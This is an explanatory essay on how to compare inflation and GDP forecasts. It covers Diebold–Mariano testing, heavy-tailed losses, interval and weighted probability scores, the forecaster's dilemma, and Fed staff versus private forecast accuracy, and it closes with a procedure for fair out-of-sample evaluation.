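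They illustrate this by comparing forecasts of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a deliberately poor forecast of zero growth. From 2000 to 2019 the professionals' root mean squared error was 22 per cent of the zero-growth forecast's, and the DM statistic was −7.27, where a negative value favours the professionals. Adding the first three quarters of 2020 lowered the ratio to 16 per cent. But the statistic shrank to −1.92 and was no longer significant, because the zero-growth forecast's very large errors had raised the variance of the difference in losses even more than its mean.

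For a crisis with a known date, Iacone and colleagues suggest a different test, which compares the loss difference in the crisis quarter with the distribution of differences in the other quarters. In simulations with 80 forecasts, they made one forecaster's information much noisier in the last quarter only. In the most extreme case, their test detected the change 67 per cent of the time and the Diebold–Mariano test 3 per cent. Their test shows that relative accuracy was abnormal in the crisis, but it does not show which model to use over the next twenty years.

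The Diebold–Mariano test can also reject too often. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, study loss differences whose extremes are so frequent that the variance is infinite. In some of their simulations, a test meant to reject a true hypothesis of equal accuracy 5 per cent of the time rejected it 70 per cent of the time, and a longer sample did not help. Squaring the errors makes infinite variance more likely. If the chance of an error larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the errors have a finite variance. But the chance of a squared error larger than x then falls only in proportion to 1/x^1.5, so the squared errors have an infinite variance.

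They propose subsampling, which takes the critical values from the same statistic calculated on many shorter stretches of the data. In their application to exchange-rate risk, this reversed the finding that a sophisticated model beat simple rolling-window forecasts. Their data are financial, and a hundred quarters of inflation errors are too few to establish whether the variance is infinite. Subsampling also has little relevant data to use when only one stretch contains a crisis.

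Year-ahead forecasts are also harder to compare, because consecutive errors cover overlapping periods and so are strongly correlated. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) finds that beyond some degree of correlation the test has no power and can also reject a true hypothesis of equal accuracy. *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, by Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, shows that when average relative accuracy changes over time, the test almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal average accuracy in large samples. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

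### Test periods without a crisis

A calm test period may look safer, but it can produce a confident mistake. Suppose two forecasters publish intervals meant to contain inflation 98 per cent of the time. Both intervals have the same centre, but one is 3 points wide and the other 4. A standard score for such intervals, where lower is better, is

score = width + (2/α)·(distance by which inflation falls outside)

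Suppose two forecast intervals have the same centre, but one is a percentage point narrower. With α = 0.02, the interval score is the interval's width plus 100 for each point by which inflation falls outside it, and lower scores are better. When inflation stays inside both intervals, the narrower one scores better by 1. When inflation falls outside both, the narrower one misses by an extra half point, which adds 50 to its score, so it does worse by 49. If that happens in one quarter in 25 and inflation otherwise stays inside both, the wider interval is better on average. But if such quarters are independent, a ten-year test has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of them, in which case the narrower interval scores better in all 40 quarters.

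Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, proves that this is a general weakness. When misses are scarce, the probability that the Diebold–Mariano test finds the less cautious forecaster significantly better is at least roughly the probability of seeing no miss, whichever forecaster is really better. The effective sample size is the number of misses, not the number of quarters. In 250-day tests on seven stock indices, 18.4 per cent of the significant results in favour of the less cautious model contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9 per cent of those in favour of the more cautious model.

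A modeller who tested inflation forecasts on 1985–2007 alone ran the same risk. Narrow intervals and a fixed trend would have looked excellent.

### Accuracy conditional on the state of the economy

The best model may depend on conditions that a forecaster can observe. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, published in its final form in 2006, test whether anything known when the forecasts were made predicts which one will be more accurate. The hypothesis of equal accuracy becomes

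E[d(t+1), given information at t] = 0

The modeller chooses a short list of variables h(t), such as a constant and a business-cycle indicator, and multiplies each by the next loss difference to get Z(t+1) = h(t)·d(t+1). If the hypothesis is true, each of these products averages zero. The test statistic for forecasts one quarter ahead is

n·Z̄′·Ω⁻¹·Z̄

where n is the number of forecasts, Z̄ is the list of averages and Ω is the average of Z·Z′. With two variables in h, a value above 5.99 rejects equal accuracy at the 5 per cent level. Dotsey and colleagues used this method, with the regression of d on h described earlier, to test Stock and Watson's finding that Phillips curves help mainly when unemployment is far from normal.

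With a perfect warning signal, the forecaster could use A in calm quarters and B in the crisis, lowering the MSFE from 1.00, for B alone, to 0.90. If the signal is on in 20 quarters, including seven of the eight crisis quarters, switching gives an MSFE of 0.98. If it is on in only six of the crisis quarters, the MSFE rises to 1.04, and the forecaster would do better to use B all the time. A rule for switching models is therefore useful only if its signal is very reliable, and few candidate signals have been tested on more than a handful of crises.

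The method has two other limits. It requires models with a finite memory, such as those estimated on a rolling window, so it does not strictly cover a model fitted to an expanding sample. And *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* shows that the hypothesis of equal conditional accuracy cannot hold under rolling estimation, so rejecting it is not very informative. The regression of d on observable conditions is still useful for describing when each model did better, provided that the modeller reports how few episodes it is based on.

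### Rankings that change over time

If nobody knows in advance which conditions matter, the alternative is to follow relative accuracy through time. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, propose two tests for this. Their fluctuation test calculates a local version of the Diebold–Mariano statistic in a moving window of k quarters:

F(t) = (sum of d over the window) / (s·√k)

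The test uses the largest absolute value of F over all windows. Its critical value is higher than 1.96 because searching many windows makes a large value more likely. It is about 3.0 when each window covers 30 per cent of the test period. The second test looks for a one-time reversal, meaning a single date at which the ranking switched. Martins and Perron (2015), in *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, suggest applying standard tests for structural change to the average loss difference instead.

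*Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* (Rossi, 2021) uses inflation forecasts to show how averages can hide bias. Both the Federal Reserve's staff and the professional forecasters predicted too little inflation in the 1970s and too much for two decades after 1980. Over the whole period the errors cancelled, and an ordinary test found no bias in either set, with p-values of about 0.8. A version of the fluctuation test rejected unbiasedness for both. Rossi also shows that a change in a model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. A forecaster who finds a break in the slope of the Phillips curve still has to check whether the forecasts got worse.

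The fluctuation test suits slow changes better than a short crisis. With a window of 32 quarters and seven lags in s, F is only −0.15 in the windows without a crisis, although A was more accurate in every one of those quarters. F is this small because s is estimated over the whole test period, so the crisis raises it. In the windows that contain the crisis, F is 2.2, still below the critical value of 3.0. The difference is therefore not significant in any window, even though the ranking differs between calm and crisis quarters.

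A plot of cumulated loss differences is simpler and in this case more informative. It adds up d from the start of the test:

C(t) = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(t)

The line rises when B forecasts more accurately than A and falls when A is more accurate. If the crisis comes after 60 calm quarters, the line slips to −6.6, jumps to 49.4 in two years and then drifts down to 45.0. The plot shows that B's overall lead comes from one episode and that A has been more accurate since. It does not measure statistical significance, but formal tests are also of little help with that when the sample contains only one crisis.

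### Scoring only the crisis quarters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why ranking forecasters on crisis quarters alone rewards the wrong forecasters. The practice is appealing because forecasts matter most in crises. Newspapers did this informally after 2008, when they celebrated economists who had predicted the financial crisis.

In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and a larger random surprise. One forecaster knows the predictable part and reports it. Another always forecasts zero, the long-run average. A third, the extremist, knows the predictable part but always adds 2.5 to it, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the outcomes.

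| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Predictable part plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist, who exaggerates every forecast, is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the extreme outcomes. Most of those outcomes were extreme because of a large positive surprise that no honest forecast could have included, so exaggerated forecasts come closer to them.

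The same thing happens in the inflation contest. Suppose inflation is 2 per cent in every calm quarter and 7 per cent in every crisis quarter, and model C always forecasts 7 per cent. In the crisis, model C's MSFE is zero, against 9 for B and 16 for A, but over the whole test it is 23. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that exaggeration carries no risk when forecasts are scored only in a crisis, because nobody checks the forecast if the disaster does not happen.

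It is unfair to rank models only on quarters in which inflation turned out to be above 5 per cent. Evaluators can instead group quarters by what the forecaster knew or predicted beforehand, for example by measuring a model's accuracy when it forecast inflation above 5 per cent or when unemployment was very low.

Giving crisis quarters extra weight instead of discarding the others only makes the distortion smaller. Suppose the score for a probability forecast is multiplied by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome y. If the forecaster believes that outcomes have density g(y), the report with the best expected score is

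f(y) = w(y)·g(y) / ∫ w(z)·g(z) dz

If an evaluation gives high-inflation outcomes double weight, a forecaster who thinks high inflation has a 10 per cent chance gets the best expected score by reporting 0.2/1.1, or 18 per cent. If all other outcomes get zero weight, the best report is 100 per cent.

### Probability scores that emphasize high inflation

Forecasts of the whole probability distribution can be scored better by weighting thresholds instead of outcomes. For a single threshold of 5 per cent, the score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of exceeding it and the outcome, which is 1 if inflation exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 7.4 per cent in every quarter, which is the actual share of crisis quarters, and an alarmist always gives 100 per cent. In the crisis quarters alone they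 score 0.86 and 0, so the alarmist scores better. Over all 108 quarters they score 0.07 and 0.93, because the score penalizes false alarms in calm quarters even though it concerns only high inflation.

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score extends this to many thresholds:

∫ w(z)·[F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that inflation will be z or lower, and 1(y ≤ z) equals 1 if actual inflation y was z or lower and 0 otherwise. If the weight w(z) is 1 everywhere, the score is the ordinary one for a whole distribution. Setting w(z) to zero below 5 per cent limits the comparison to the probabilities of high inflation. A forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting honest beliefs.

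Lerch and colleagues applied these scores, for which lower is better, to forecasts of US inflation one quarter ahead, from 1985 to mid-2011. High inflation here means more than 0.98 per cent in the quarter, or about 4 per cent a year. Inflation was that high in roughly a tenth of the quarters.

| Model | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only | All quarters, weight on high thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
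| Autoregression | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Autoregression with drifting parameters and stochastic volatility | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| VAR | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |
| VAR with drifting parameters and stochastic volatility | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |

The plain VAR scores worst over all quarters but best over the high-inflation quarters alone. Weighting the thresholds restores the original ranking. Scoring only the high-inflation quarters also makes all four models look better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to believe.

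Weighted scores add no information about crises, however. If inflation never exceeds the threshold during the test, the forecaster who gave high inflation the smallest probability gets the best score. Coelho found the same bias towards the less cautious forecaster. In simulations by Lerch and colleagues, tests based on weighted scores were not consistently better at detecting the superior forecast than tests based on ordinary scores. For single-number forecasts, they also see no obvious way to put extra weight on extremes without rewarding exaggeration.

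### Federal Reserve staff and private forecasters

A comparison from the Dallas Fed shows how much one average can conceal in real data. In *Fed's forecasting edge ebbed prepandemic, persisted in downside inflation surprises*, Chudik and Martínez García (2026) compared the Board staff's forecasts of CPI inflation over the next four quarters with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. They used 318 staff forecasts from July 1980 to December 2019. Errors are actual inflation minus the forecast, so the positive percentiles show how far each group underpredicted inflation.

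| | Blue Chip | Fed staff | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE | 1.58 | 1.63 | 1.54 |
| 5th percentile of errors | −2.61 | −2.63 | −2.51 |
| 10th percentile | −2.04 | −1.84 | −1.93 |
| 90th percentile | 1.20 | 1.61 | 1.32 |
| 95th percentile | 1.60 | 2.17 | 1.87 |

In root mean squared error the two groups differ by only 0.02 percentage points. The average of the two forecasts does slightly better than either, for a reason that is exact:

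MSFE of the average = average of the two MSFEs − ¼ × (mean squared gap between the forecasts)

The figures imply a mean squared difference of about 0.26 between the two forecasts, so they typically differed by about half a percentage point. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.92. Combining the forecasts therefore does little to reduce the error when both groups fail to predict a surge.

The tails differ more. The private forecasters' large underpredictions were smaller than the staff's, which would matter most to someone worried about a surge in inflation. The staff did better at the 10th percentile, when inflation came in low. Slightly higher private forecasts would explain part of this pattern. Adding 0.2 points to every staff forecast would give both groups the same 10th percentile and close half the gap at the 90th. The remaining gap suggests that the staff's errors were also more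 spread out.

The ranking also changed over time. In moving windows of 100 releases, or about twelve years, the staff were more accurate early on, but the private forecasters were generally more accurate from the deflation scare of the early 2000s onward. Chudik and Martínez García report no significance tests. The 318 releases provide much less evidence than 318 independent forecasts would, because the staff produced about eight forecasts a year, each covering four quarters. The test therefore contains only about 39 separate years.

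A small difference in accuracy during one crisis could reverse the overall result. The private forecasters' lead in total squared errors is about 0.05 × 318 = 16. If the test had also included a year with eight releases in which the staff missed by 4.8 points and the private forecasters by 5, that year alone would have cancelled a lead built up over four decades. The test period starts just after the inflation peak of 1980 and ends before the pandemic, so it provides little evidence about who forecasts better in a surge.

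*Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse* (Steil and Schuster, 2026) goes further, claiming that the inflation forecasts of the FOMC, the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, are systematically less accurate than private ones. The Dallas Fed figures do not test this claim because they cover the staff's forecasts, not the committee's. But the Chicago Fed found that the FOMC's one-year-ahead forecasts had smaller average errors than those of large banks, both before and after the pandemic. Steil and Schuster's criticism is stronger at longer horizons, where the committee's median projections are almost always very close to its 2 per cent target and would look accurate in calm decades even without any forecasting skill.

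### Excluding crises or keeping them

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving short periods of extreme instability out of the comparison. In their GDP example, three quarters were enough to hide a difference in forecast accuracy that was obvious in the other eighty. Exclusion also makes sense if the crisis is unlikely to recur in the same form. A model's forecast of output during a lockdown is weak evidence of its accuracy in an ordinary recession.

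The case for excluding crisis quarters is weaker for inflation, because a central bank that wants to be ready for another surge needs to know how a model performed in the last one. Without the eight crisis quarters, A wins with an MSFE of 0.25 against 0.36, but that result leaves out its 4-point misses. Scoring only the crisis rewards models that always predict a surge, which is the forecaster's dilemma. Removing quarters because inflation was extreme creates the reverse problem, since it rewards models that never predict one.

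It is better to keep every quarter in the main result and report alongside it the results that exclude each crisis. Spring 2020 is a reasonable exception for output and employment, because an outside event justifies excluding it and the dates do not depend on anyone's forecast errors. If B is more accurate only when the crisis is included, the choice between A and B depends on how likely another crisis is and how much damage it would do. A statistical test on one episode cannot settle that choice, and reporting a significance level should not obscure this.

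### A procedure for comparing inflation forecasts

The first step is to use data as first published. Statistical agencies revise GDP, and estimates of slack change with it, so a model tested on today's figures uses information that no forecaster had. Lerch and colleagues gave each model only the data available in the quarter of the forecast and used the second published estimate as the outcome. Stevanović estimated his models for 2021 on the data available that January. Language models need a stricter rule because their training text may contain the outcome, so a clean test uses only months after that text ends.

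The modeller should also fix the test periods, the crisis dates and the measure of accuracy before seeing any results. In the contest, starting the test after the crisis changes which model wins, and so does switching from squared to absolute errors. A modeller who makes these choices after seeing the results can therefore justify either model.

A model has to be tuned on different data from the data used to test it. Suppose A's forecasts were too low in every quarter, by an average of 0.76 points. Adding 0.76 points to each forecast would cut A's MSFE from 1.42 to 0.84 and put it ahead of B, but nobody could have known that average before the test. The same objection applies to a shrinkage setting, a window length or an outlier rule that a modeller picks because it did well in 2021. Modellers should make these choices using data from an earlier period and run the final test only once.

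The modeller can then test the model on one whole episode at a time, leaving out 2021–2023, fitting the model to everything else and forecasting those years, then doing the same for the 1970s, 2008–2009 and 2020. For forecasts a year ahead, the modeller should also leave out the quarters on either side, since their data overlap with the episode. This tests whether relationships estimated from some crises help to forecast another. It does not show what a forecaster could have done at the time, because the model used to forecast the 1970s is fitted to later data. The results will rarely be conclusive, since even if two models are equally good, one of them will forecast more accurately in all four episodes one time in eight.

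Forecasts made from a fixed starting point test whether a model could have predicted a surge before it began, while forecasts updated each month test how quickly the model adjusts once a surge has begun. Stevanović ran the first kind of test, forecasting all of 2021 using only information up to December 2020. In the earlier example of inflation climbing from 1 to 8 per cent over 16 months, a forecast that repeats the latest rate misses by only about 0.4 points when updated every month, but by an average of 3.7 points when made once at the start. A fair test of early warning also needs many starting points in calm years, because a model that predicted the 2021 surge may also have predicted several others that did not happen.
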